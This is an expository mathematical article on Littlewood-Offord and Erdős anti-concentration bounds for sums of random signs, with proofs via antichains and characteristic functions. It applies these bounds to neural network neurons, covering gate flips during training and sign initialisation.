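# Littlewood-Offord Bounds for Sums of Random Signs, and Their Use in Analysing Neural Networks

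## Random signs, neurons and short intervals

The Littlewood-Offord problem, from probability theory and combinatorics, concerns a sum of fixed numbers whose signs are chosen by independent fair coin tosses. The problem is to find how likely the sum is to land in a given short interval, and how that probability depends on the numbers. J. E. Littlewood and A. C. Offord met the problem in 1943 while studying the roots of random polynomials. In 1945 Paul Erdős proved the best possible bound when all n numbers have absolute value at least 1. The sum then lands in any given interval of length 2 (counting only one endpoint) with probability at most about 0.8/√n.

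A neuron in an artificial neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and responds according to where the total lies relative to a threshold. When the weights or the inputs are random signs, the total is a Littlewood-Offord sum, so a bound on its probability of landing in a short interval also bounds how often the neuron is close to its threshold.

### Rademacher sums and the concentration function

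A Rademacher variable, or random sign, equals +1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each. A Rademacher sum is

S = a_1 e_1 + a_2 e_2 + ... + a_n e_n,

where the coefficients a_i are fixed real numbers and the e_i are independent random signs. One can picture S as the position of a walker after n steps, where step i has length |a_i| and goes left or right at random. Bhattacharya, Crane and Johnston (2025), in *Recurrence, transience and anti-concentration of Rademacher random walks*, study exactly these walks. There are 2^n sign patterns, all equally likely, so the probability of an event is the number of patterns that produce it divided by 2^n. The mean of S is zero. To get the variance, square S and average: each e_i² equals 1, so every a_i² survives, while every cross term a_i a_j e_i e_j averages to zero. The standard deviation of S is therefore the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector,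 √(a_1² + ... + a_n²), or ‖a‖ for short.

An atom of S is a single value that S takes with positive probability. When several sign patterns lead to the same total, their probabilities pile up on one atom. The concentration function, which goes back to Paul Lévy, measures this piling up at any chosen length r:

Q(S, r) = the largest value, over all real x, of P(x < S ≤ x + r).

The interval here includes its right endpoint but not its left. Bhattacharya and colleagues use this convention and warn that authors differ on it. Krishnapur's lecture notes, *Anti-concentration inequalities*, use closed intervals and measure them by half their length. The choice can matter a lot for sums with atoms. If S takes only even values, a half-open interval of length 2 contains one even number, while a closed interval of length 2 can contain two.

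An anti-concentration result is an upper bound on Q(S, r), which limits the probability that S falls in any one short interval. In *The anti-concentration phenomenon with respect to random permutations*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) distinguish a discrete setting, where the event is S = x for a single value x, from a continuous one, where S falls in a short interval around some point. Both settings occur with neurons. They coincide when r is at most the smallest gap between possible values of S, and Q(S, r) is then the probability of the most likely value.

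A few properties of Q follow almost at once from the definition:

- An interval of length mr splits into m pieces of length r, so Q(S, mr) is at most m times Q(S, r).
- Adding a constant to S leaves Q unchanged, because it only slides the intervals along the line.
- Multiplying S by a positive number c stretches the picture: Q(cS, r) = Q(S, r/c).
- Adding an independent random variable Y never increases Q. For each value of Y, the event that S + Y lies in a given interval is the event that S lies in a shifted interval of the same length, and that has probability at most Q(S, r). Averaging over Y preserves the bound.

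The last property lets us discard any awkward terms of a Rademacher sum and bound Q for the terms that remain.

Tail bounds, also called concentration inequalities, limit how often S strays far from its mean, whereas anti-concentration bounds limit how often S falls within any one short interval. The standard tail bound for Rademacher sums is Hoeffding's inequality: the probability that |S| reaches t‖a‖ is at most 2 exp(−t²/2), which is less than 0.0007 for t = 4. A variable that always equals 0 satisfies every tail bound but has Q = 1 at every interval length.

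Krishnapur explains the difference as one of scale, using the number of heads in n fair tosses. For n = 10,000, the standard deviation is 50. The count falls between 4,800 and 5,200 more than 99.99 per cent of the time, and tail bounds describe deviations on this scale. It falls within one standard deviation of 5,000 about 68 per cent of the time, as the normal curve predicts. The probability of exactly 5,000 heads is about 0.008, and narrowing the window around 5,000 any further does not reduce it. Anti-concentration bounds address this smallest scale, where the discreteness of the sum matters.

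### Three sums worked by hand

Let all four coefficients equal 1. Of the 16 sign patterns, one gives −4, four give −2, six give 0, four give 2 and one gives 4. The most likely total is 0, with probability 6/16 = 0.375. Neighbouring totals are 2 apart, so Q(S, r) = 0.375 for every positive r up to 2. For r between 2 and 4, an interval can contain two neighbouring totals, and Q rises to 10/16 = 0.625.

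The standard deviation of this sum is 2. A normal variable with the same standard deviation has a density of at most 0.2, so its probability of landing in an interval of length r is at most 0.2r, which tends to 0 as r does.

| Interval length r | Four coefficients equal to 1: Q(S, r) | Normal variable, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.683 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.383 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.197 |
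| 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.040 |
| 0.02 | 0.375 | 0.004 |

At length 2 the agreement is already close, even with only four terms, but for shorter intervals the normal approximation fails. This is consistent with the central limit theorem. Nguyen and Vu (2013), in *Small ball probability, Inverse theorems, and applications*, recall that for equal coefficients S/‖a‖ approaches a standard normal variable with an error of order 1/√n, the Berry-Esseen rate. The central atom is also of order 1/√n (0.375 for n = 4, about 0.08 for n = 100), so an approximation with that error can fail to capture it.

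Now let one coefficient be 1 and all the others 0. The sum is e_1, which equals +1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each, so Q(S, r) is 1/2 for every r up to 2 and 1 for larger r. Adding more zero coefficients doesn't change this, so the sum has no anti-concentration in the sense of a bound that improves as n grows. The tail bound still holds just as it does for equal coefficients, because it depends on the coefficients only through ‖a‖.

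Finally, take the coefficients 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. No two sign patterns give the same total. If two patterns first differ at the coefficient c, that difference separates their totals by 2c, and the later coefficients, which add up to less than c, can reduce the gap by less than 2c. The 16 totals are the odd multiples of 1/8 from −15/8 to 15/8, each with probability 1/16. If the halving continues to n coefficients, each total has probability 1/2^n, which is less than one in a million for n = 20.

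The totals in this example are evenly spaced, so an interval of length 1 contains a quarter of them whether there are four coefficients or twenty, even though the probability of any single total shrinks as n grows. The distribution of S approaches the uniform distribution on the interval from −2 to 2, for which Q(S, r) is r/4. The central limit theorem fails, as Krishnapur notes for coefficients that at least double from one to the next, because the largest term is as big as all the rest together.

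Both of the last two sums have a dominant coefficient. In the halving sequence, the coefficient 1 accounts for about 87 per cent of the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector. Yet the halving sum has only tiny atoms, while the other sum has an atom of probability 1/2. How concentrated a sum is therefore depends on the arithmetic of the coefficients as well as the size of the largest one. The arithmetic here means how often different sign patterns produce the same or nearly the same total.

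### Neurons, gates and starting weights

Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a neuron as a function that takes inputs x_1, ..., x_n and returns σ(w_1 x_1 + ... + w_n x_n + b). The w_i are the weights, b is the bias and σ is the activation function. The quantity inside the brackets is the pre-activation, z. A neural network connects neurons so that the outputs of some become the inputs of others, usually in successive layers.

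Two activation functions matter most for what follows. A threshold neuron outputs one of two values depending on whether z is at least 0, that is, whether the weighted sum is at least −b. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. ReLU is the default inside modern networks. The threshold function is rare there because, as *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) explains, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, which gives gradient-based training no information for adjusting the weights.

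That kind of training starts from a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, write out the gradient for a network with one layer of m ReLU neurons, no biases, and output f(x) = (1/√m)(u_1 ReLU(z_1) + ... + u_m ReLU(z_m)). With half the squared error as the loss, an example with input x and desired output y contributes

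(f(x) − y) · (u_k/√m) · g_k · x

to the gradient for the weights of neuron k. Here g_k is 1 if the pre-activation z_k is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. This factor is the neuron's gate. When it is 0, the example has no influence on that neuron's weights, however large the error f(x) − y may be.

Gradient descent also needs a starting point, the initialisation. The weights are usually drawn at random, because two neurons that start with the same incoming weights and the same output weight receive the same gradient at every step and stay identical. Gaussian initialisation draws the weights from a normal distribution. Sign initialisation, also called Rademacher initialisation, sets each weight to a random sign times a fixed scale s. It is a special choice, since the default for linear layers in PyTorch is uniform between −1/√d and 1/√d for d inputs, according to *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU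 Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026). The initialisation can decide what a network learns. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent can learn the product of all the input signs from a sign initialisation, but fails to do so in any polynomial number of steps from a Gaussian one.

### Two readings of a neuron as a Rademacher sum

In the random-weight reading, the input x is fixed and each weight is an independent random sign times s. The weighted sum is then s x_1 e_1 + ... + s x_n e_n, a Rademacher sum whose coefficients are the input values times s. The bias only shifts this sum, so it doesn't affect Q. The probability is over the random draw of the network's weights. Because the neurons in a layer draw their weights independently from the same distribution, the probability of an event is also the expected share of neurons in the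 layer for which it happens.

Suppose that during training a neuron's weight vector moves by at most R while its bias stays fixed. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its pre-activation on an input x changes by at most R‖x‖. The gate can therefore flip only if the initial pre-activation z was close to zero, with −R‖x‖ ≤ z < R‖x‖. This interval has length 2R‖x‖, so the probability that z lies in it is at most Q(S, 2R‖x‖), where S is the initial weighted sum. Du and colleagues use this argument to show that most gates in a wide network keep their initial state throughout training, which makes training tractable to analyse. Their initial weights are Gaussian with variance 1 and their inputs have length 1, so the probability is at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.008 for R = 0.01.

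Sign weights can be far worse. With weights ±1, no bias and the input (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which also has length 1, the pre-activation is half of the four-term sum above, so it is exactly zero with probability 0.375. On average, more than a third of the neurons therefore start at their switching point, where an arbitrarily small change in the weights can turn them off.

In the random-input reading, the weights are fixed and the inputs are independent random signs, so the weights are the coefficients of the Rademacher sum. Q then limits the share of inputs on which the neuron is close to its threshold, where a small disturbance can change its output. Flipping the sign of input i alone changes the output of a threshold neuron exactly when T + b + |w_i| is at least 0 and T + b − |w_i| is below 0, where T is the weighted sum of the other inputs. This confines T to an interval of length 2|w_i|,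 so the probability of a change is at most Q(T, 2|w_i|). For example, if five voters each choose +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss and the neuron reports the majority, changing one vote alters the result exactly when the other four are tied, which again has probability 0.375.

Theorists often study networks on sign inputs because the inputs are simple but the target function can still be hard. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, train a two-layer ReLU network to compute the negated product of two input signs when a third sign is correlated with the answer. The remaining d − 3 inputs are independent random signs. The initial weight vectors are random points on a sphere. If we hold them fixed, the d − 3 random signs contribute a Rademacher sum to each pre-activation.

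Abbe and colleagues use uniform random signs for both the inputs and the starting weights, so a pre-activation can be treated as a random sum with either the weights or the inputs held fixed. In both cases, every coefficient has size 1. With 100 inputs and no bias, a pre-activation is exactly zero with probability about 0.08.

The random-input reading applies throughout training, provided the inputs are new and so independent of the weights. The random-weight reading is exact only at initialisation, because after one gradient step the weights depend on the data and are no longer independent signs. Results about later stages of training must therefore compare the current weights with the initial ones, as the gate-flip argument does through the distance R.

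## The Littlewood-Offord theorem and Erdős's proof

Littlewood and Offord came to random signs through algebra. In *On the number of real roots of a random algebraic equation. II* (1939), they asked how many real roots one should expect if one picks an equation of degree n at random. One of their models was the polynomial

f(x) = e_0 + e_1 x + e_2 x² + ... + e_n xⁿ,

with an independent random sign for each coefficient. At any fixed x, f(x) is a Rademacher sum whose coefficients are the powers of x.

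Littlewood and Offord's early estimate was far too high. *On the average number of real roots of a random algebraic equation* (Kac, 1943) reports their estimate that a polynomial with n random coefficients has on average at most 25(log n)² + 12 log n real roots when n is at least 2,000, whether the coefficients are random signs, uniform or normal. For normal coefficients, Kac proved that the average grows like (2/π) log n and never exceeds that by more than 14/π. With 2,000 normal coefficients, Littlewood and Offord's upper bound on the average is more than 1,500 real roots, and Kac's is less than 10.

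Short intervals matter here because the natural way to find real roots is to look for sign changes. If f is negative at one point and positive at a nearby one, it has a root between them. This test misses two roots that are very close together, because f returns to its original sign after the second. But f stays close to zero between such roots, so one can show that close pairs are rare by bounding the probability that f(x) is near zero at a fixed x.

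### The bound with a logarithm

Littlewood and Offord (1943) proved a bound of this kind as a lemma in *On the number of real roots of a random algebraic equation (III)*. They took n complex numbers of absolute value at least 1, formed all 2^n signed sums, and showed that any circle of radius r contains at most c·r·2^n·(log n)/√n of them, for some constant c. For real coefficients, this means Q(S, 2) is at most of order (log n)/√n. The lemma assumes only a minimum size for the coefficients, so it holds even where the central limit theorem fails.

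Krishnapur reconstructs the argument in a slightly sharper form, and the reconstruction reveals where the logarithm comes from. Make the coefficients positive and sort them in increasing order. Two extreme cases are easy:

- If all the coefficients lie between A and 2A for some A, no term dominates. The Berry-Esseen theorem then compares S with a normal variable and gives a bound of order 1/√n.
- If each coefficient is at least twice the one before it, any two totals differ by at least 2. A half-open interval of length 2 then contains at most one total, which has probability 1/2^n.

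For a general list of coefficients, we start from the smallest and mark each one that is at least double the last marked one. If this marks at least log₂ n coefficients, they alone give a bound of 1/n. Otherwise the marks divide the list into fewer than log₂ n blocks, so the longest block has more than n/log₂ n terms. The coefficients within each block agree up to a factor of 2. Discarding the terms outside the longest block never lowers Q, so that block gives a bound of order √(log n)/√n. Littlewood and Offord's bound had log n in place of √(log n) because they had only a weaker forerunner of the Berry-Esseen theorem, due to Lyapunov.

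### Erdős's theorem

Erdős (1945), in *On a lemma of Littlewood and Offord*, removed the logarithm for real coefficients and found the best possible bound, without using the central limit theorem at all. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, and ⌊n/2⌋ for n/2 rounded down. If every coefficient satisfies |a_i| ≥ 1, then

Q(S, 2) ≤ C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) / 2^n ≤ √(2/(πn)).

Erdős stated this for open intervals. *Uniformly cross intersecting families* (Alon and Lubetzky, 2018) gives a version for half-open intervals, which matches the definition of Q used here.

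The threshold 1 only sets the scale. If the smallest coefficient has absolute value δ > 0, dividing the sum by δ shows that Q(S, 2δ) obeys the same bound. Since any single point lies in an interval of length 2δ, S takes any given value x with probability at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋)/2^n whenever no coefficient is zero. Grebennikov and Kwan (2025), in *Geometric Littlewood–Offord problems via lattice point counting*, call this the discrete form of the problem and the interval version the small-ball form.

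The proof has three steps.

If a_i is negative, we can replace a_i by −a_i and e_i by −e_i. The product a_i e_i stays the same, and −e_i is still a random sign independent of the others. So we may assume that every a_i is at least 1.

**From sign patterns to sets.** Describe each sign pattern by the set of indices i for which e_i = +1. Suppose that two different sets A and B both give totals in the interval (x, x + 2], and that B contains A. Passing from A to B turns some minus signs into plus signs and leaves the others alone, so it raises the total by

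2 × (the sum of a_i over the indices in B but not in A).

There is at least one such index and its coefficient is at least 1, so the total rises by at least 2. But two numbers in a half-open interval of length 2 differ by less than 2. This contradiction shows that no set in the collection contains another, which means the collection is an antichain.

For the coefficients 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2, four of the 16 sign patterns give totals in the interval (−1, 1], a probability of 0.25. The totals are −0.7, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. The corresponding sets of coefficients with plus signs are {1, 1.5}, {1.2, 1.5}, {1, 2} and {1.2, 2}, and none of these sets contains another. No other half-open interval of length 2 has a higher probability, and the theorem's upper bound is 0.375.

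By Sperner's theorem, which Erdős quoted from a 1928 paper, an antichain of subsets of an n-element set has at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) members. The short proof below counts chains. Krishnapur credits it to Katona, while Alon and Lubetzky credit the same idea to Lubell.

Adding the n elements to the empty set one at a time produces a chain of n + 1 sets, each containing the ones before it. There are n! possible orders, and each gives a different chain. A set A with k elements lies on a chain exactly when its elements are added before all the others. Its elements can come in k! orders and the remaining elements in (n − k)! orders, so A lies on k!(n − k)! of the n! chains, which is a fraction 1/C(n, k).

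On a single chain, one of any two sets always contains the other, so a chain passes through at most one member of an antichain. The fractions for the different members therefore count separate chains, and they add up to at most 1:

sum over the members A of 1/C(n, |A|) ≤ 1,

where |A| is the number of elements of A. The numbers C(n, k) grow until k reaches the middle and then shrink, because C(n, k + 1)/C(n, k) = (n − k)/(k + 1), which is at least 1 only while k ≤ (n − 1)/2. Every term in the sum is therefore at least 1/C(n, ⌊n/2⌋), and the antichain has at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) members. Dividing by the 2^n sign patterns proves the theorem.

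For n = 4 there are 24 chains. A set of two elements lies on 4 of them, a set of one or three elements on 6, and the empty set and the full set on all 24. An antichain therefore has at most 24/4 = 6 members, and the six two-element sets form an antichain of that size.

### Equal coefficients attain the bound

The bound is attained for every n when all the coefficients equal 1. A pattern with k plus signs then has the total 2k − n, so the C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) patterns with ⌊n/2⌋ plus signs all have the same total. The bound therefore cannot be improved without assuming more about the coefficients than a minimum size. Distinct coefficients can give much smaller probabilities, depending on their arithmetic structure.

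The interval must also be half-open. With four coefficients equal to 1, the sum lies in the closed interval from 0 to 2 with probability 0.625, which exceeds the bound of 0.375.

The bound is 252/1,024, or 0.246, for n = 10 and 0.0796 for n = 100. The table compares these values with the formula √(2/(πn)) and with the probability that a normal variable lies between −1 and 1 when its standard deviation is √n, the same as that of the equal-coefficient sum.

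| n | Erdős's bound | √(2/(πn)) | Normal variable in an interval of length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.399 | 0.383 |
| 10 | 0.246 | 0.252 | 0.248 |
| 100 | 0.0796 | 0.0798 | 0.0797 |
| 1,000 | 0.0252 | 0.0252 | 0.0252 |

The peak density of that normal variable is 1/√(2πn), and multiplying by the interval length 2 gives √(2/(πn)). So in the worst case the theorem allows, an interval of length 2 holds about as much probability as the central limit theorem predicts for equal coefficients. The 1943 lemma is much weaker at these sizes, since (log n)/√n is 0.46 for n = 100 even before multiplying by the unspecified constant.

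The square root makes the bound fall slowly. Halving it takes four times as many coefficients, and getting it below 1 per cent takes more than 6,000.

Baldi and Vershynin (2019), in *Polynomial threshold functions, hyperplane arrangements, and random tensors*, slightly improve the bound on the probability that S equals a single nonzero value u. Because S and −S have the same distribution, S is as likely to equal u as −u. We can therefore multiply u by a new random sign without changing the probability, which becomes the probability that S minus this signed copy of u is zero. That difference is a Rademacher sum with n + 1 nonzero coefficients, so the bound for n + 1 applies. In a neuron with a nonzero bias b, the bias thus counts as one more coefficient when we bound the probability that the pre-activation is exactly zero. The bound improves only when n is even, since the bounds for an odd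 number and the next even number are equal. For n = 2, it falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

### Longer intervals

For a whole number r, Q(S, 2r) is at most r times Q(S, 2), and so at most r times Erdős's bound. Erdős also proved a sharper bound, which is best possible. If every |a_i| is at least 1, the number of sign patterns whose sums lie in an interval of length 2r is at most the sum of the r largest binomial coefficients C(n, k).

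His own proof gradually replaces the smallest and largest sets in the collection with sets nearer the middle. Counting chains is quicker. Each new element in a chain raises the total by at least 2. If r + 1 sets on one chain gave totals in the interval, the lowest and highest totals would differ by at least 2r, which is impossible in a half-open interval of length 2r. So each chain passes through at most r sets of the collection, and the fractions 1/C(n, |A|) now add up to at most r instead of 1.

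The sets of size k contribute at most 1 to the sum of fractions, and exactly 1 when the collection includes all C(n, k) of them. Since the sum is at most r, the largest possible collection consists of all the sets of the r sizes for which C(n, k) is largest. Coefficients all equal to 1 attain this bound too.

For n = 10 and an interval of length 6, the three largest binomial coefficients are 252, 210 and 210, which gives a bound of 672/1,024 = 0.656. Three times the basic bound is 0.738. For n = 100 and an interval of length 10, the two bounds are 0.383 and 0.398. The difference grows with r, because r copies of the largest coefficient eventually exceed 2^n, which makes the multiplied bound useless.

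Alon and Lubetzky state the result for any r half-open intervals of length 2, which need not be adjacent. The same chain count proves this, because each chain has at most one sum in each interval.

Both versions still measure length in units of the smallest coefficient, so a single tiny coefficient would make them useless if we could not leave it out.

### When only some coefficients are large

Suppose that at least k of the coefficients have size at least δ, and that the others are arbitrary, perhaps zero. Then

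Q(S, 2δ) ≤ C(k, ⌊k/2⌋) / 2^k ≤ √(2/(πk)).

We can prove this by fixing the signs of all but the k large terms. Adding independent terms to a sum cannot raise Q, so applying Erdős's theorem to the k large terms gives the bound.

This form suits neurons, whose inputs and weights usually vary widely in size. If a neuron has random ±1 weights and an input of 1,000 coordinates, of which 100 have size at least 0.1, then its pre-activation lands in any given half-open interval of length 0.2 with probability at most 0.0796, whatever the other 900 coordinates are.

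We can choose δ freely, and the best choice depends on the length of the interval. Suppose 25 coefficients equal 1 and another 75 equal 0.1. For an interval of length 0.2, we can set δ = 0.1 and use all 100 coefficients, which gives a bound of 0.0796. For an interval of length 2, keeping δ = 0.1 means covering it with ten intervals of length 0.2, and the sum of the ten largest binomial coefficients, divided by 2^100, gives a bound of 0.68. Setting δ = 1 uses only the 25 large coefficients but gives a tighter bound of 0.155.

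Even with the best choice of δ, the bound can be far above the true probability. For example, the halving sequence with ten coefficients runs from 1 down to 1/512. All ten have size at least 1/512, so the theorem bounds Q(S, 1/256) by 0.246, whereas the true value is 1/1,024. For an interval of length 1, only two coefficients reach the required size of 1/2, so the bound is 0.5, although the true probability is about 0.25. Later results replace the count of large coefficients with the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector, and their proofs use characteristic functions.

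Erdős himself used the trick of fixing signs to treat complex coefficients. If a complex number has absolute value at least 1, its real or imaginary part has size at least 1/√2. So at least half of the coefficients have a large real part, or at least half have a large imaginary part, and by symmetry we may assume it is the real part. Once the signs of the remaining terms are fixed, the sum can lie in a circle of radius r only if its real part lies in an interval of length 2r. The bound for real coefficients then gives a probability at most of order r/√n. This removes the logarithm from Littlewood and Offord's bound for complex coefficients as well, but doesn't give the best constant.

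The same version settles the difficulty with close pairs of roots. In *On the number of real roots of a random algebraic equation*, Erdős and Offord (1956) apply it to the random-sign polynomial f at a fixed x between 0 and 1. The coefficients 1, x, x², ... shrink, but if x is at least 1 − 1/m, the first m of them are all at least 1/e. With k = m and δ = 1/e, the value f(x) falls within 1/e of any given number with probability at most √(2/(πm)). The number of such intervals needed to cover the range from −K√m to K√m is proportional to K√m, so the probability that f(x) lies in this range is at most proportional to K. They conclude that |f(x)| exceeds K times the smaller of √n and 1/√(1 − x), except with probability at most 10K.

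Up to a constant factor, that smaller number is the standard deviation of f(x), so f(x) is rarely tiny compared with its usual size. Erdős and Offord then show that, apart from a small set of exceptional polynomials, two roots in a sufficiently short interval would force f to be tiny throughout it. Counting sign changes therefore misses few roots, and most equations of degree n with random-sign coefficients have about (2/π) log n real roots, the same as Kac's figure for normal coefficients. They also report a complete count for degree 8 with the constant term fixed at 1: of the 256 equations, 58 have no real root, 190 have two and 8 have four. The average is 1.61, while the formula gives 1.32.

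### Sums of vectors

Erdős conjectured that his bound also holds when the coefficients are vectors of length at least 1 and an open ball of radius 1 replaces the interval. He said he could not even show that the proportion of sums in such a ball tends to zero. Kleitman (1965), in *On a lemma of Littlewood and Offord on the distribution of certain sums*, and Katona proved the conjecture in the plane. Nguyen and Vu credit Kleitman with the proof for every dimension. The bound is C(n, ⌊n/2⌋)/2^n in all dimensions.

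The antichain argument no longer suffices, because adding vectors need not move the sum in one direction. Kleitman's later argument, set out in full in Phelan (2018), *On a lemma of Littlewood and Offord*, removes the vectors one by one. For the sum to land in a region R, the sum of the first n − 1 terms must land in R − a_n or R + a_n, depending on the last sign. These copies are offset by 2|a_n| ≥ 2, so they cannot overlap if any two points of R are less than 2 apart. This reduces the problem for n vectors and one region to a problem for n − 1 vectors and two regions, so the induction has to handle any number of regions at once. It bounds the number of sign choices that land the sum in any of k regions by the sum of the k largest binomial coefficients. Pascal's rule for adding neighbouring binomial coefficients makes the counts match exactly.

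Vector sums describe several neurons that receive the same random sign inputs. The vector a_i lists the neurons' weights for input i, and the vector sum lists each neuron's weighted sum, without its bias. Kleitman's theorem bounds the probability that all these weighted sums are close to their thresholds at once. The bound doesn't improve with the number of neurons, since the vectors a_i could all lie along one line.

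The problem is harder for a polynomial in the random signs than for a sum, and the bounds for polynomials kept a logarithmic factor for much longer. *Optimal bound for the polynomial Littlewood-Offord problem* (Grebennikov, 2026) presents a proof by the AI model GPT-6 Pro that removes this factor. The proof shows that if a polynomial of degree d has r terms of degree d that share no variables, it equals zero with probability at most C_d/√r, where the constant C_d depends only on d.

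## Bounds for intervals of any length

The bound from Erdős's theorem depends on the number of coefficients of size at least δ, and for uneven coefficients it can be poor even with the best choice of δ. Suppose the coefficients are 1, 1/√2, 1/√3, ..., 1/√n and the interval has length 1. Lowering δ admits more coefficients (about 1/δ² of them) but also cuts the interval into more pieces (1/(2δ) of them), and the two effects cancel. The best bound is 0.37, however large n is. But the squared length of the coefficient vector, ‖a‖² = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n, grows without limit, so S spreads out and the true probability tends to zero. Bounds that use ‖a‖ also shrink as ‖a‖ grows.

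This section tests the bounds on two coefficient vectors of Euclidean length 1. The flat vector has 100 coefficients of 0.1, and the lopsided vector has one coefficient of 0.8 and 100 of 0.06. The flat sum is roughly normal on a grid of spacing 0.2. The lopsided sum has two humps, centred at 0.8 and −0.8, each with standard deviation 0.6. The probability that |S| is at most 0.1 is 0.080 for the flat vector and 0.069 for the lopsided one. Below, M is the largest absolute value of the coefficients.

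### Esseen's inequality and the ratio bound

The characteristic function of S is the average of e^(iuS), as a function of the real number u. For a Rademacher sum it is real, because S and −S have the same distribution, and it equals the average of cos(uS). The signs are independent, and the average of e^(iu·a_i·e_i) is cos(a_i u), so

φ(u) = cos(a_1 u) · cos(a_2 u) · ... · cos(a_n u).

Esseen's inequality, which Eliseeva and Zaitsev (2012), in *Estimates for the concentration functions of weighted sums of independent random variables*, state for any random variable, turns a bound on φ into a bound on Q:

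Q(S, r) ≤ C · r · ∫ |φ(u)| du, with u running from 0 to 1/r,

where C is an absolute constant. If S stays within r of some point most of the time, then |φ(u)| is large for all u well below 1/r. A small average of |φ| over that range therefore rules out such concentration.

The proof needs one auxiliary function, K(y) = 2(1 − cos y)/y², with K(0) = 1. It is never negative, it decreases from 0 to 2π, and it equals twice the integral of (1 − t)cos(ty) over t from 0 to 1. Fix a centre c and a number T > 0 with Tr at most 4π. Whenever S lies within r/2 of c, K(T(S − c)) is at least K(Tr/2), so

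P(|S − c| ≤ r/2) ≤ (average of K(T(S − c))) / K(Tr/2).

To compute the average, we average the cosine inside the integral. By symmetry the average of cos(tT(S − c)) is cos(tTc)·φ(tT), which is at most |φ(tT)|. Substituting u = tT gives

P(|S − c| ≤ r/2) ≤ (2/T) · ∫ |φ(u)| du / K(Tr/2), with u from 0 to T.

Choosing T = 1/r gives Esseen's inequality with C = 2.05, for closed intervals as well as half-open ones.

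The ratio bound needs only one more fact. Keller and Klein (2020), in *Proof of Tomaszewski's Conjecture on Randomly Signed Sums*, note that |cos y| ≤ exp(−y²/2) as long as |y| is at most about 1.778. Let m be the larger of r and M, and take T = 1.777/m. For every u up to T, each a_i u is then in the permitted range, so

|φ(u)| ≤ exp(−‖a‖²u²/2).

The integral of the right-hand side over all positive u is √(π/2)/‖a‖. Since an interval of length r fits inside one of length m, we can apply the previous inequality with m in place of r. Collecting the constants gives

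Q(S, r) ≤ 1.51 · max(r, M) / ‖a‖.

The maximum appears because cosines are periodic. For the flat vector, φ(u) = cos(0.1u)^100 drops quickly from 1 but returns to 1 at u = 10π, and integrating past that point does not improve the bound. These returns reflect the atoms of S, whose probabilities stay the same as the interval shrinks. The flat vector's largest atom has probability 0.080, and the bound for arbitrarily short intervals is 0.151, so the ratio bound is within a factor of 2 for such intervals.

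If a neuron has no bias and its weights are random signs times s, then on a fixed input x its pre-activation lies within t of zero with probability at most 1.51 · max(2t/s, largest |x_i|)/‖x‖. Increasing s reduces only the first term in the maximum. If x has exactly two nonzero coordinates, equal in size, the pre-activation is exactly zero with probability 1/2 for every s. With Gaussian weights of the same variance, the corresponding bound is 0.80t/(s‖x‖), which tends to zero with t for any nonzero input.

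For P(|S| ≤ 0.1) the interval has length 0.2. The ratio bound gives 0.30 for the flat vector and 1.2 for the lopsided one, which is uninformative because a probability is at most 1. We can get a useful bound for the lopsided vector by discarding the coefficient 0.8, since removing an independent term never lowers Q. The remaining 100 coefficients have Euclidean length 0.6, so the bound becomes 1.51 × 0.2/0.6 = 0.50.

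Discarding large terms doesn't help with the halving sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, ..., because the remaining terms also form a halving sequence. Here Esseen's inequality itself is much stronger than the ratio bound. With 20 terms, the product of cosines is almost exactly sin(2u)/(2u) for u up to 100. Integrating its absolute value up to u = 100 gives Q(S, 0.01) ≤ 0.046, while the ratio bound exceeds 1 for every r. The true value is 0.0025. Eliseeva and Zaitsev note that Esseen's integral has the right order of magnitude when φ is never negative. In this example φ changes sign, and the factor by which the bound exceeds the true value grows like log(1/r).

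### The Kolmogorov-Rogozin inequality

An older inequality treats large coefficients more gently. Let X_1, ..., X_n be any independent random variables, and choose for each one a length r_i no greater than r. The Kolmogorov-Rogozin inequality, in the form that Eliseeva and Zaitsev give, is

Q(X_1 + ... + X_n, r) ≤ C · r / √( sum of r_i² (1 − Q(X_i, r_i)) ).

According to *The sharp form of the Kolmogorov–Rogozin inequality and a conjecture of Leader–Radcliffe* (Juškevičius, 2022), Doeblin and Lévy began this line of work, Kolmogorov proved a bound within a logarithmic factor of the right order, and Rogozin removed that factor.

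An interval of length |a_i| contains at most one of the two values of a_i e_i, so Q(a_i e_i, |a_i|) = 1/2. Taking r_i to be the smaller of r and |a_i| gives, with a new constant,

Q(S, r) ≤ C · r / √( sum of min(r, |a_i|)² ).

The new bound implies the ratio bound, up to the constant. If r is at least M, the sum under the root is ‖a‖². If r is smaller, each min(r, |a_i|) is at least |a_i| r/M, so the right-hand side is at most C·M/‖a‖. The new bound is better when one coefficient dominates, because it caps the dominant term at r, whereas that term sets the scale of the whole ratio bound. With r = 0.2, the factor multiplying C for the lopsided vector is 0.32 in the new bound and 0.8 in the ratio bound. For the flat vector, it is 0.2 in both.

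Statements of this inequality usually leave C unspecified. Juškevičius found the best possible bound when the interval length is the same for every summand. If Q(X_i, 2) is at most α_i, the sum is most concentrated when each X_i is a mixture of two uniform distributions on evenly spaced points. Random signs are the case α_i = 1/2, where the result reduces to Erdős's bound. The main step of the proof again counts members of chains, now for collections in which an element can occur more than once.

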